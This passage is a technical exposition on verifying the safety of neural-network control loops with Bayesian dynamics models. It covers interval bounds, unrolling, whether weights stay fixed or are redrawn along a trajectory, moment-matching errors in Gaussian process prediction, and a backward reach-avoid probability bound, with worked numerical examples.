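### The policy reacts to the prediction

In a closed loop the action depends on the state, and a proof that bounds the two separately ignores this dependence. For the system $x' = x + u$ with the policy $u = -0.5x$, the true closed loop is $x' = 0.5x$, so the interval $[-1,1]$ shrinks to $[-0.5,0.5]$ in one step. A verifier that first bounds the action gets $u \in [-0.5,0.5]$, adds this to $x \in [-1,1]$, and returns $[-1.5,1.5]$. The upper bound of 1.5 combines a state of 1 with an action of 0.5, but the policy's action at that state is $-0.5$. After ten steps the true half-width is about 0.001 and the computed one is about 58.

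*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) calls this the dependency problem and separates it from the wrapping effect. The dependency problem arises even in one dimension, where rotation is impossible. In practice the two problems often occur together. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), directly combining a reachability computation for the network with one for the system often led to rapidly compounding errors.

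*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) partly remedies this by dividing the states into cells and bounding the actions for each cell. With ten cells in the example, the rightmost is $[0.8,1]$, with actions in $[-0.5,-0.4]$ and next states in $[0.3,0.6]$. Together the ten cells give $[-0.6,0.6]$, which is close to the true range. However, each cell needs a separate calculation, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

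The feedback also amplifies errors in the model. If a predicted state is slightly off, the policy chooses a different action, which can push the next prediction further off. A policy for getting round an obstacle has to choose between left and right, so it can be very sensitive to the puck's position near the line where it switches. Suppose it pushes the puck sideways with full force, towards whichever side the puck is already on. Two pucks that start 0.02 apart on opposite sides of that line, with no sideways speed, are still 0.02 apart after one step but 0.48 apart after five.

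Such drift can take the trajectory into regions with little training data, where weight boxes that were safe near the data may fail. A certificate for the first step does not cover these regions. The 2019 method allows for errors in the dynamics by enlarging the set of next states, but doing so requires a bound on the error. Where there are no data, that bound must come from the model itself or from outside knowledge of the system.

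### Unrolling the steps into one network

One possible fix is to certify all the steps at once. The engineer makes $N$ copies of the dynamics model and the policy and connects them in sequence to form one deep network that maps $x_0$ to the whole sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$. All copies of the dynamics model share the same weights. This method, called unrolling, is an established way to verify recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next.

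Unrolling does produce a trajectory guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian dynamics model has no noise, and the weight-box test accepts a box only if every trajectory from $T$ under the box's weights reaches $G$ without first leaving $S$. The total probability mass of the accepted boxes is then a lower bound on the probability of drawing one weight vector that works for every starting state in $T$. This guarantee assumes that the weights stay fixed along the trajectory. If they were redrawn at each step, each copy of the network would need its own random weights, and the boxes would have to cover many more dimensions.

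The unrolled network gets large quickly. The puck's model has 50 hidden units, so unrolling it for 25 steps takes 1,250, not counting the policy. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) concludes that unrolling works only for small networks and few time steps.

With interval bound propagation, unrolling does not even tighten the bounds. The algorithm already puts a new box around the values after every layer, so it computes the same boxes whether the engineer runs it once on the unrolled network or $N$ times on the original. And the wrapping effect occurs between layers just as it does between time steps. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analyse networks whose layers are random rotations in $n$ dimensions. Each layer multiplies the half-width of the computed box by about

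$$\sqrt{2n/\pi}.$$

For 50 units this factor is 5.6, so after ten layers the half-width grows by a factor of about 30 million, while the smallest box around the true output grows by a factor of only 5.6.

Interval bounds can grow much more slowly in trained networks than under random rotations. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) trace the looseness of these bounds to missed cancellations. For a linear network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the half-widths of the best box come from $|W_L \cdots W_1|$. The interval method instead uses $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$, taking absolute values before positive and negative terms can cancel. They find that training a network with interval bounds makes the bounds much tighter but lowers the network's accuracy. For a dynamics model, that would mean a tighter proof about a less accurate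 model of the system.

Unrolling helps when the verifier can use relations between variables across several steps. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) prove that unrolling never loosens the bounds for a broad class of verifiers that describe each layer by its own constraints and solve for all layers together. This is because the step-by-step method replaces each intermediate set with a simple enclosure and so admits states that no trajectory visits. The result does not extend to forward linear bound propagation, for which they found a network whose unrolled bounds were looser.

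Their main test uses an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to imitate a cart that balances a pole under a fixed controller. The step-by-step boxes became far too large within 8 steps, while the unrolled network gave informative bounds for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. Unrolling the first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time, compared with 3.1 seconds for the step-by-step method.

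Noise weakens the case for unrolling. The noise at each step becomes an additional input to the unrolled network, so a system with four noisy coordinates gets 120 extra inputs over 30 steps. These inputs need bounds, and Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the engineer has to cut off its tails. The verifier then covers the worst case at every step. For $x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k$ with noise cut off at three standard deviations, it must allow for a drift of $90\sigma$ after 30 steps, although without the cut-off the sum has a standard deviation of only $5.5\sigma$. All 30 noise values stay within the limits with a probability of only 92%, so the cut-off alone takes 8 percentage points off the guaranteed probability.

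Chen and colleagues also tested a cart-pole model with a disturbance of at most 0.05 in each coordinate. The unrolled bounds were tighter again, but both methods became too conservative after three steps. The disturbance could explain this, but so could the verifier, which was weaker than the one in the first test.

A compromise is to unroll a few steps at a time and draw a new box after each group. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this approach to split a long problem into smaller ones. In the rotation example, a verifier that handles linear steps exactly and draws a new box after every fifth step ends with a half-width of 2 instead of 32. The states within each group still need checking, because a trajectory could hit an obstacle between two boxes.

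### When one step is enough

A single one-step certificate is enough if it proves that every state in a set $T$ leads to a state in $T$. Then $x_0 \in T$ implies $x_1 \in T$, which implies $x_2 \in T$, and so on. If $T$ also lies inside $S$, a trajectory that starts in $T$ is safe at every step. Enclosure errors can't accumulate, because each step starts again from the same set.

In the example with $u = -0.5x$, the ten cells prove that $[-1,1]$ maps into $[-0.6,0.6]$, so a state that starts in $[-1,1]$ stays there at every future step. The cruder bound of $[-1.5,1.5]$ for the same system cannot prove this because it extends outside $[-1,1]$. For the puck, $T$ must exclude states from which a collision is unavoidable, so near the obstacle it can contain only low speeds toward it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) also uses such sets. Its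 algorithm computes reachable sets until they settle into an invariant set or it reaches a step limit.

Suppose a uniform certificate for a Bayesian dynamics model proves that at least 90% of the posterior mass belongs to networks that map $T$ into itself under a policy that stays the same at every step. If the system draws its weights once and has no noise, it stays in $T$ forever with probability at least 0.9. If it redraws them at each step, the guarantee weakens with every additional step. Bounded noise is acceptable if $T$ still maps into itself for every allowed noise value, as $[-1,1]$ does under $x' = 0.5x + v$ with $|v| \le 0.5$. Gaussian noise eventually carries the state out of any bounded set. Even if the state stays in $T$, the puck may never reach the goal.

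## Deciding whether the weights stay fixed along a trajectory

A single prediction uses one draw of the weights, but a trajectory uses the model $N$ times, so anyone who computes its probability has to decide whether all the steps share one draw. We can either draw one weight vector from the posterior at the start and use it for the whole trajectory (fixed weights), or draw a new one at every step (redrawn weights). Both choices give the same distribution for $x_1$, but they can give different distributions from $x_2$ onwards. Sometimes the difference is large enough that the probability of safety is near 1 under one choice and one half under the other.

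### What each reading assumes

In a remark in their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues explain that they average over the posterior at every time step, which they describe as common in the literature, so the weights change during a trajectory. Every probability they certify is therefore for a trajectory whose weights are redrawn at each step.

Redrawing the weights at each step makes the state a Markov process, meaning the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The same posterior predictive distribution therefore applies at every step, however the system reached its present state. The calculation that works backward from the goal relies on this.

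With fixed weights, the history matters even when the present state is known, because earlier states carry information about the weights. Take the model $x_{k+1} = w x_k$, where $w$ is either 0.9 or 1.1. If the state has moved from 1 to 1.1, then $w$ must be 1.1 and the next state will be 1.21. If it has come down to 1.1 from about 1.222, then $w$ must be 0.9 and the next state will be 0.99.

We can restore the Markov property by making the weights part of the state. For the puck, this increases the number of coordinates from 4 to 558, far too many for any method that divides the state space into cells. When the posterior is a set of 500 sampled networks and the policy is given, we can instead compute the reach-avoid probability for each network separately and average the results. This takes less computation, but still requires 500 calculations instead of one.

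Reinforcement learning researchers have used both readings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) represent uncertainty about the dynamics with an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. To predict the future, the researchers simulate 20 copies of the system, called particles. The variant TS1 randomly selects one of the five networks for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole trial.

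Chua and colleagues assume that the true dynamics do not change over time, and note that TS∞ captures this. TS∞ also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among particles that share a network comes from noise, and the gaps between the group averages come from differences between the networks. Under TS1, every particle passes through several networks, so the two can't be separated this way.

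In their experiments, the choice of propagation method mattered much less than the choice of model, but this is weak evidence about safety. They measured the reward collected in tasks such as balancing a pole and running, and the probability of a rare failure could change a lot while average reward changes only modestly. Their controller also replanned at every step from the actual state, which limits the damage from a bad prediction many steps ahead.

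The weights of a dynamics model should stay fixed along a trajectory, because the posterior describes uncertainty about a single unchanging system. The engineer doesn't know the puck's mass or coefficient of friction, but both stay the same from step to step. Disturbances that do differ at every step, such as gusts of wind, belong in the noise term $v_k$, which is drawn again at each step whether or not the weights are.

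Modeling the weights as redrawn at every step suits a Bayesian policy that draws new weights each time it chooses an action. The controller itself is random in this case, and an unlucky draw at one step doesn't affect the next draw. If a policy draws its weights only once, when the robot starts up, the weights should be modeled as fixed. For policies, the engineer therefore has to check when the software draws the weights.

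### Redrawing can hide failures or exaggerate them

Suppose the weight in $x_{k+1} = w x_k$ is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the starting state is $x_0 = 1$, and states above 2 are unsafe. What is the chance of an unsafe state within 10 steps?

With fixed weights it is 50%. If $w = 1.1$, the state grows by 10% at every step and reaches $1.1^8 = 2.14$ at step 8. If $w = 0.9$, it shrinks towards 0.

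With redrawn weights there are $2^{10} = 1024$ equally likely sequences of draws. The state exceeds 2 if the first eight draws are all 1.1, which leaves the last two free and accounts for 4 sequences. It also exceeds 2 at step 10 if exactly one of the first eight draws is 0.9 and all the others are 1.1, since $1.1^9 \times 0.9 = 2.12$. That accounts for 8 more. No other sequence gets there, so the probability is

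$$\frac{12}{1024} \approx 1.2\%.$$

An engineer who redraws the weights could thus correctly prove that the redrawn model is safe with probability 98.8%, while the real system has a 50% chance of failing. Tests of one-step predictions would not reveal the difference, because the prediction from any given state is $0.9x$ or $1.1x$ with equal probability whether the weights are fixed or redrawn.

Redrawing can also make a system look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 1% of the posterior mass belongs to networks that fail immediately from any state, and the rest never fail. With fixed weights, the probability of staying safe is 0.99 for any number of steps. If the weights are redrawn at every step, the probability of staying safe for 50 steps falls to $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, because each step brings another 1% chance of drawing a network that fails.

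A wrong network often makes errors in the same direction at every step, and with fixed weights these errors add up. If the model adds an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the puck's position at each step, the total error after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.25 when the same error recurs each time. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only 0.05.

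The opposite effect occurs in isolation when the risk does not depend on the state. Let $r(w)$ be the probability that the network with weights $w$ keeps the system safe for one more step, whatever the state. The probability of staying safe for $N$ steps is $\mathbb{E}[r(w)^N]$ if the weights are fixed and $(\mathbb{E}[r(w)])^N$ if they are redrawn at each step. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second, so redrawing the weights is a conservative simplification in this case.

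In a closed loop, the risk usually depends on the state, and both effects can occur together. So a lower bound on safety for redrawn weights is not generally a lower bound for fixed weights, or vice versa. The probabilities Wicker and colleagues certify hold for a puck whose physics changes randomly at every step. For a puck with constant physics, they could be too high or too low. The error should be small where the sampled networks nearly agree but could be large elsewhere.

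### Four ways to chain a certificate

How a one-step certificate extends over time also depends on whether it is uniform or pointwise. Suppose the system has no noise and the policy is the same at every step, and let $T$ be a set of safe states. A uniform certificate with bound $p$ then means that every network in a single group, holding at least $p$ of the posterior mass, maps all of $T$ into $T$. With a pointwise certificate, the group may differ from state to state.

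If the system starts in $T$, the probability that it stays there for $N$ steps is at least:

| Certificate | Fixed weights | Redrawn weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $p$, for every $N$ | $p^N$ |
| Pointwise | no guarantee after the first step | $p^N$ |

The entry for a uniform certificate and fixed weights follows from the earlier argument about a set that maps into itself. If the weights are redrawn at each step, each draw is independent of the current state. Each draw therefore keeps a state that is in $T$ inside $T$ with probability at least $p$, so the trajectory stays in $T$ for all $N$ steps with probability at least $p^N$. This argument needs only the pointwise certificate. A uniform certificate doesn't improve the bound, because the probability is exactly $p^N$ in the example where 1% of the networks always fail.

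The bound $p^N$ requires very strong one-step certificates. A guarantee of 0.95 requires $p = 0.999$ over 50 steps and $p = 0.99995$ over 1,000 steps. The bound does not shrink as $N$ grows if a Bayesian policy may only draw weights from a set in which every network is already proven safe, because then $p = 1$.

A pointwise certificate with fixed weights can fail completely. Let the state be a single number, let $T$ be the interval $[0, 101]$, and let the posterior consist of 100 equally likely networks, numbered 1 to 100. Network $i$ predicts the next state $i$ from almost everywhere. The exception is a narrow spike around the state $i$ itself, where the prediction shoots up and leaves $T$. (A ReLU network with three hidden units can compute such a function.)

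The spikes don't overlap, so at any state at most one of the 100 networks leaves $T$, and the pointwise certificate holds with $p = 0.99$. But suppose the weights stay fixed along a trajectory that starts at $x_0 = 0$. If the draw is network 37, the first step leads to state 37, the only place where that network fails, and the second step leaves $T$. The same happens with every other network, so the probability of staying in $T$ for two steps is 0.

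A higher $p$ doesn't help. With a million networks of the same kind, the pointwise certificate has $p = 0.999999$, and every trajectory with fixed weights still fails at the second step. The certificate for state 37 averages over the whole posterior, but with fixed weights a system that started at 0 is in state 37 only if the draw was network 37, which fails there. If the weights are redrawn at each step, the system fails only when a draw repeats the one before it, so with 100 networks it stays in $T$ for 50 steps with probability $0.99^{49} = 0.61$. The uniform certificate has $p = 0$ here because every network has a spike somewhere in $T$.

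This matters for any method that divides $T$ into cells and searches each cell separately for safe weight boxes. The certificate is uniform within a cell, but the safe weights may differ from cell to cell. In the example, the engineer could put one cell around each spike, and every cell would get a bound of 0.99 even though no network is safe in all of them.

To get a guarantee for fixed weights, the engineer can test the same weight boxes in every cell and count only those that pass in all of them. A cruder way is to add up the largest fractions that could fail in each cell. If at most a fraction $\delta$ of the mass fails in each of $m$ cells, then at least $1 - m\delta$ of the mass is safe in all of them. With 100 cells and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0, which is also the true value in the example.

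The puck has to travel to its goal, so its certificates may lead from one set $T_0$ to $T_1$, then to $T_2$, and so on. For fixed weights, the same caution applies to the steps as to the cells. If each of 50 uniform certificates has a bound of 0.99 but the safe weights may differ between them, the guarantee is only $1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$, which is lower than the 0.605 for redrawn weights. If the same 99% of the mass passes every test, the guarantee is 0.99. Unrolling the steps into one network automatically checks that the same weights pass at every step, because each weight box has to pass for the whole trajectory.

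Noise changes these results because it is new at every step even when the weights are fixed. Suppose that networks holding at least $p$ of the mass map all of $T$ into a smaller set inside $T$, and that the noise is too small to carry the state from there out of $T$ with probability at least $q$ at each step. The guarantee is then

$$p\,q^N \text{ with fixed weights}, \qquad (pq)^N \text{ with redrawn weights}.$$

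For $p = 0.99$, $q = 0.999$ and 50 steps, this gives 0.942 and 0.575. If the noise is bounded and the margin is wide enough, $q$ equals 1 and the table applies unchanged. With Gaussian noise, $q$ is below 1 for any bounded set, so even the guarantee for fixed weights tends to 0 as the number of steps grows.

Noise doesn't make the pointwise certificate sufficient for fixed weights either. In the spike example, small noise moves the state slightly away from 37, but a slightly wider spike still covers it. Larger noise would often move the state past the spike, but proving that this makes the system safe would require analyzing the noise and the networks together, which the pointwise certificate doesn't do.

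### How much uncertainty redrawing removes

Most research on this problem concerns Gaussian processes rather than Bayesian neural networks. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so one sampled function corresponds to one weight vector. A common way to predict several steps ahead is moment matching, which replaces the distribution of each state with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance and feeds it into the next step. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, point out that earlier methods of this kind treat the present state as independent of the model. That independence holds only at the start, since the model produces every later state.

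Their main example is the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + B,$$

where $a$ is a known positive number and $B$ is an unknown constant with mean 0 and variance $\beta$. Whatever the value of $B$, the state settles at $B/a$, so the variance of the state in the long run is $\beta/a^2$.

Now simulate the equation in small time steps of length $h$. Euler's method gives $x_{n+1} = (1-ah)\,x_n + hB$. If $\Sigma_n$ is the variance of $x_n$, and we treat $x_n$ and $B$ as independent, the variances follow

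$$\Sigma_{n+1} = (1-ah)^2\,\Sigma_n + h^2\beta.$$

To find where this settles, set $\Sigma_{n+1} = \Sigma_n$ and solve:

$$\Sigma = \frac{\beta}{a^2}\cdot\frac{ah}{2-ah}.$$

For $ah = 0.1$ the second factor is $1/19$, so the computed variance is 19 times too small. Shorter time steps, which normally make a simulation more accurate, make this error worse. At $ah = 0.01$ the variance is 199 times too small. This happens because assuming independence has the same effect as drawing a new $B$ at every step, and the draws cancel more completely when there are more of them per second.

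The calculation leaves out the covariance between the state and $B$, which adds a term $2h(1-ah)\,\mathrm{cov}(x_n, B)$ to the variance at each step. This covariance starts at 0 and grows to $\beta/a$. With this term included, the variance settles at the correct value, $\beta/a^2$. Euler's method does not cause the error. Ridderbusch and colleagues also solve the equation exactly within each step, and the independence assumption still makes the variance about 20 times too small at $ah = 0.1$.

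An error this large would invalidate a safety certificate. Suppose $a = \beta = 1$ and states above 2 are unsafe. The true long-run standard deviation is 1, so at any late time the state is unsafe with probability 2.3%. The calculation with $h = 0.1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.23 and puts the probability of an unsafe state below $10^{-17}$.

A nonlinear test gave a similar result. Ridderbusch and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on nine noisy observations of the system $dx/dt = x\cos x$. To get the correct answer, they sampled 5,000 functions and followed each one from 150 starting values. The method that assumed independence gave a substantially different spread, and its error again grew as the steps got shorter.

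They conclude that earlier multi-step predictions have probably understated their uncertainty, but they call for further study of models that predict the next state directly, as the Bayesian neural networks here do. For such a model, a shorter step usually means more frequent measurements. The extra data reduce model uncertainty, which could partly mask the error.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) still uses moment matching to compute ellipsoids intended to enclose the trajectory with a stated probability. For a system that doesn't change over time, such ellipsoids can be too small if the calculation ignores the correlation between state and model.

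Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the independence assumption as treating an unknown constant as if it were noise. They compare four small systems, each simulated 20,000 times. Two of them are

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + v_k \quad\text{and}\quad x_{k+1} = (0.95 + \theta)\,x_k + v_k,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown constant with a Gaussian distribution and $v_k$ is noise. The other two use a new $\theta$ at every step, and their trajectories spread out much less.

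If the unknown offset $\theta$ has variance $\sigma^2$, it contributes $400\sigma^2$ to the long-run variance of the state when it is constant and $10.3\sigma^2$, which is 39 times less, when it is redrawn at every step. These values come from the formula of Ridderbusch and colleagues with $ah = 0.05$.

Redrawing the unknown factor can hide an unstable system. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.05. If $\theta$ stays fixed, there is a 16% probability that it is above 0.05, in which case the factor is above 1 and the state grows without limit. Redrawing $\theta$ at every step mixes these large factors with smaller ones, so the variance stays bounded and the system looks stable.

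The error from redrawing $\theta$ at every step also depends on how smoothly the functions vary. Hewing and colleagues show that redrawing mimics a Gaussian process whose values at nearby states are almost unrelated. For such a process, successive predictions are nearly independent as long as the state keeps moving to new places, even though the function is fixed. With a smooth model, predictions at nearby states are strongly correlated. The puck moves only a short distance per step, so one network's errors at successive states will usually be similar, and redrawing will be a poor approximation.

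### Keeping one sampled model for the whole trajectory

Simulating a Bayesian neural network with fixed weights requires only drawing one weight vector, running the loop to the end, and repeating with another draw. A Gaussian process takes more work because a computer can't store an entire sampled function. Hewing and colleagues draw $x_1$ from the prediction at $x_0$, add this transition to the data as if it were an observation, and draw $x_2$ from the updated model, so each new state is consistent with the ones before it. This procedure is exact, but the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. They also approximate each sampled function by a sum of simple functions with random coefficients. With this approximation, the computation grows only linearly with the horizon, and the results in their examples were almost the same.

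Simulated trajectories show some of the places the system can go, but the real trajectory may lie between or outside them. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) turns such samples into a trajectory guarantee. It calculates how many functions to draw so that at least one is very probably within $\varepsilon$ of the true dynamics everywhere.

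If each draw has a chance of at least $s$ of being that close, then $M$ draws all miss with probability at most $(1-s)^M$. They require this to be at most $\delta/2$, which gives

$$M \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log(1-s)}.$$

The other $\delta/2$ covers the possibility that the bound on $s$ is wrong. With $s = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for instance, about 5,300 draws are enough.

They then simulate every sampled function over the whole horizon, for a given sequence of actions, and put a ball around each predicted state. The radius at step $k$ is proportional to

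$$(\varepsilon + \bar v)\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}),$$

where $\bar v$ is a bound on the noise and $L$ limits how fast the dynamics can drive two nearby states apart. The balls around the one close function contain the true trajectory. Nobody knows which function that is, so the guarantee uses the balls around all of them together, and these contain the whole true trajectory with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

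Prajapat and colleagues tested this on a simulated car making an evasive lane change. They compared it with an earlier method that encloses the next state in an ellipsoid, assuming the worst possible model error at every step independently. Unlike random redrawing, the earlier method is sound for an unchanging system, but it also includes trajectories that would require the car's physics to change at every step. Its ellipsoids grew exponentially and were extremely conservative within 14 steps. The sampled functions covered all 51 steps of the manoeuvre, and with enough samples the resulting sets were small enough to show that the car stayed on the track.

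The number of functions needed for the guarantee rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the largest test used 20 million. The noise in the car example was at most $10^{-6}$. The proof requires the true dynamics to belong to a particular class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity. Prajapat and colleagues estimated $s$ from samples in their experiments, so the stated 99% confidence depends on that estimate. Since the proof uses special properties of Gaussian processes, it gives no sample size for a Bayesian neural network.

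If the dynamics are fixed, the controller can also learn during the run. Prajapat and colleagues discard a sampled function when its predictions differ too much from the state the system reaches. This would make no sense if the weights were redrawn at each step, because a model that was wrong at one step could be right at the next.

Another approach is to bound the model's error everywhere at once. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, which gives a uniform certificate for fixed dynamics. They put an ellipsoid around the predicted velocity for every combination of state and action, and scale all the ellipsoids by a common factor large enough that, with posterior probability at least $1 - \Delta$, the true dynamics lie inside every one. They then compute the states from which the system can stay safe even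 if the velocity is always the worst one in its ellipsoid. With probability at least $1 - \Delta$, all of these states are safe, and this bound doesn't fall as the horizon grows.

Covering all states and actions at once makes the ellipsoids much larger. In a test with two state coordinates and $\Delta = 0.1$, their scaling factor was 6.45, whereas covering a single state and action with 90% probability takes a factor of about 2.15. The computed set contained 63.0% of the truly safe states. Requiring the ellipsoids to be correct only at grid points reduced the factor to 4.73 and raised this share to 74.6%, but then the guarantee holds only on the grid. The factor of 6.45 was larger than necessary, since the ellipsoids covered practically all sampled dynamics when the target was 90%. Oh and colleagues assume noise-free observations and true dynamics that follow the Gaussian process prior, and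 this test satisfied both assumptions by design.

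## Computing a reach-avoid probability backward from the goal

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues published a method for proving a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability of a Bayesian dynamics model under a given policy, and they extended it in 2023. The method assumes that the model's weights are redrawn at each time step, so the future depends only on the present state. The calculation starts at the last time step, where success is easy to judge, and works back to the first.

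### The value of a state

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that the system reaches $G$ by step $N$ without first leaving $S$, given that it is in state $x$ at step $k$. At step $N$ there is no time left, so the value is 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. Earlier values follow from later ones:

$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), D)\,dx'.$$

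The indicator $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_S$ is defined the same way for $S$. So a state in the goal has value 1, a state outside both sets has value 0, and a safe state has the average value of the states it may move to next. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability $P_{\text{reach}}(x_0)$.

For each fixed state $x$, the backward calculation averages the known function $V_{k+1}$ over the possible next states $x'$. The value $V_{k+1}(x')$ already accounts for everything that could happen after that step. The calculation therefore doesn't need the distributions of $x_1$, $x_2$, and so on, which a forward calculation would need and which have no formula. BNN-DP applies the same idea to a network, with layers in place of time steps.

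The result also covers every starting state at once, but the calculation needs the value of every state the system might move to, including states that a real trajectory would rarely visit.

### From exact values to a computable bound

The recursion can't be solved exactly, because there are infinitely many states and the integral is over the posterior predictive distribution. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide $S$ and $G$ into cells and compute a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$ and step $k$, so that $K_k(q) \le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell.

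At step $N$, $K_N(q)$ is 1 if the whole cell lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. Cells in the goal keep the value 1 at every step. For each other cell, the algorithm does the following at step $k$.

1. Choose a threshold $v$ between 0 and 1.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can take anywhere in the cell. If the policy is a table with one action per cell, there is nothing to do. If it is a neural network, interval bound propagation gives a range for each component of the action.
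3. Cut off the noise at $\pm\epsilon$ in each coordinate, where $\epsilon$ is large enough that the noise stays within these limits with probability $\eta$. For $\eta = 0.99$, $\epsilon$ is 2.58 standard deviations.
4. Draw weight vectors from the posterior and widen each into a weight box. For each box, compute a set that contains every next state that any state in the cell, any action in the range, any weights in the box and any noise within the limits can produce.
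5. Keep the weight box if every cell that this landing set touches has $K_{k+1} \ge v$. Anything outside $S$ and $G$ counts as 0.
6. Make the kept boxes disjoint and add up their posterior mass. If $H$ is their union and $n$ is the number of state coordinates, then

$$K_k(q) = v\,\eta^n\,\Pr[w \in H].$$

The factor $\eta^n$ is the probability that the noise stays within its limits in all $n$ coordinates at once.

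Any choice of $v$ gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. With a higher threshold, each accepted box adds more to the bound, but fewer boxes pass. Wicker and colleagues set $v$ to the highest value of $K_{k+1}$ among the cells near $q$, which they say worked well in practice. Their general formula uses several thresholds, sorts the weights by the value of the cells they lead to, and adds up the contributions.

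### A chain of two cells

Suppose the state has one coordinate and $\eta = 0.99$. The policy drives the system from cell A to cell B and from B into the goal. In cell B, weight boxes with a total mass of 0.95 send the whole cell into the goal, for every noise value within the limits. The goal has value 1, so

$$K_{N-1}(B) = 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.941.$$

In cell A, boxes with a total mass of 0.90 send the whole cell into B. One step earlier, therefore,

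$$K_{N-2}(A) = 0.941 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.838.$$

The full set of values shows how the certified region spreads out from the goal as more time becomes available.

| Cell | Step $N$ | Step $N-1$ | Step $N-2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.838 |

A zero in this table can be the exact probability or an underestimate. Cell A has the value 0 at step $N-1$ because the algorithm has found no weights that take the system from A to the goal in the one remaining step.

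Now suppose that another 0.07 of the mass sends A to a cell C with a value of 0.5 at step $N-1$. With $v = 0.941$ these weights count for nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings them in, but then all the boxes are worth only 0.5, and the bound falls to $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 = 0.480$. Using both thresholds gives

$$0.99 \times (0.90 \times 0.941 + 0.07 \times 0.5) = 0.873.$$

### Why the bound is valid

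The proof that $K_k$ never exceeds $V_k$ works backward in time, like the algorithm. At step $N$, $K_N(q) = 1$ only if the whole cell $q$ lies in the goal, where $V_N$ is also 1. Now suppose the claim holds at step $k+1$, and take any state $x$ in a safe cell $q$.

$V_k(x)$ is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over all draws of the weights and the noise. Since $V_{k+1}$ is never negative, leaving out some of the draws can only lower this average. Leave out all weights outside $H$ and all noise outside the limits. The weights and the noise are independent, so the remaining draws have a total probability of $\eta^n \Pr[w \in H]$. Each of them lands in a cell with $K_{k+1} \ge v$, and by assumption $V_{k+1}$ is at least $v$ there too. Therefore

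$$V_k(x) \;\ge\; v\,\eta^n\,\Pr[w \in H] \;=\; K_k(q).$$

The same argument carries the claim back to $k = 0$.

One part of the proof relies on the weights being redrawn at each time step. It gives the landing state the same value whichever weights produced the step. If the weights were fixed for the whole trajectory, the chance of success from B would depend on the network that took the system there, so the two masses in the chain could not simply be multiplied.

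The last lines of the printed proof contain two errors, so an implementation should follow this argument instead. The proof multiplies by the upper end of each band of values where only the lower end is valid, and it divides by $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$ in the formula for the noise. If $\sigma$ is well below 1, the second error would make the noise look almost certain to stay within its limits.

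The mass of $H$ also needs an exact calculation. For a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, the product formula for boxes gives it. For a posterior made of 500 samples, it comes from counting the samples that fall in $H$. Wicker and colleagues also allow Monte Carlo integration for other posteriors, but this only estimates the mass, so the bound holds only with some statistical confidence.

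### The cost of cutting off the noise

Every step multiplies the bound by $\eta^n$, even if all the networks agree and every prediction is perfect. The puck has four state coordinates, so with $\eta = 0.99$ the factor is $0.99^4 = 0.961$ per step. For a state ten steps from the goal, the bound can't exceed

$$0.99^{40} = 0.669,$$

and for a state 50 steps away, it can't exceed 0.134. This loss comes from the method of proof. The noise leaves its limits fairly often over a long trajectory, but it usually does so by a small amount and causes no harm. The proof counts every such trajectory as a failure.

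A larger $\eta$ makes this loss much smaller. With $\eta = 0.9999$, the ceiling for ten steps rises to 0.996, but the noise margin also grows from 2.58 to 3.89 standard deviations. The wider margin has little effect when the noise is small compared with the cells, but when the noise is large it can enlarge the landing sets enough to touch cells with low values.

Wicker and colleagues used $\eta = 0.99$ in both papers, which makes some of their statements hard to interpret. For example, the 2021 paper describes bounds close to 1 for the puck on the open course "even order of magnitude time steps away" from the goal, but if that means about ten steps, the formula can't produce bounds that high.

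### Worst cases within a cell

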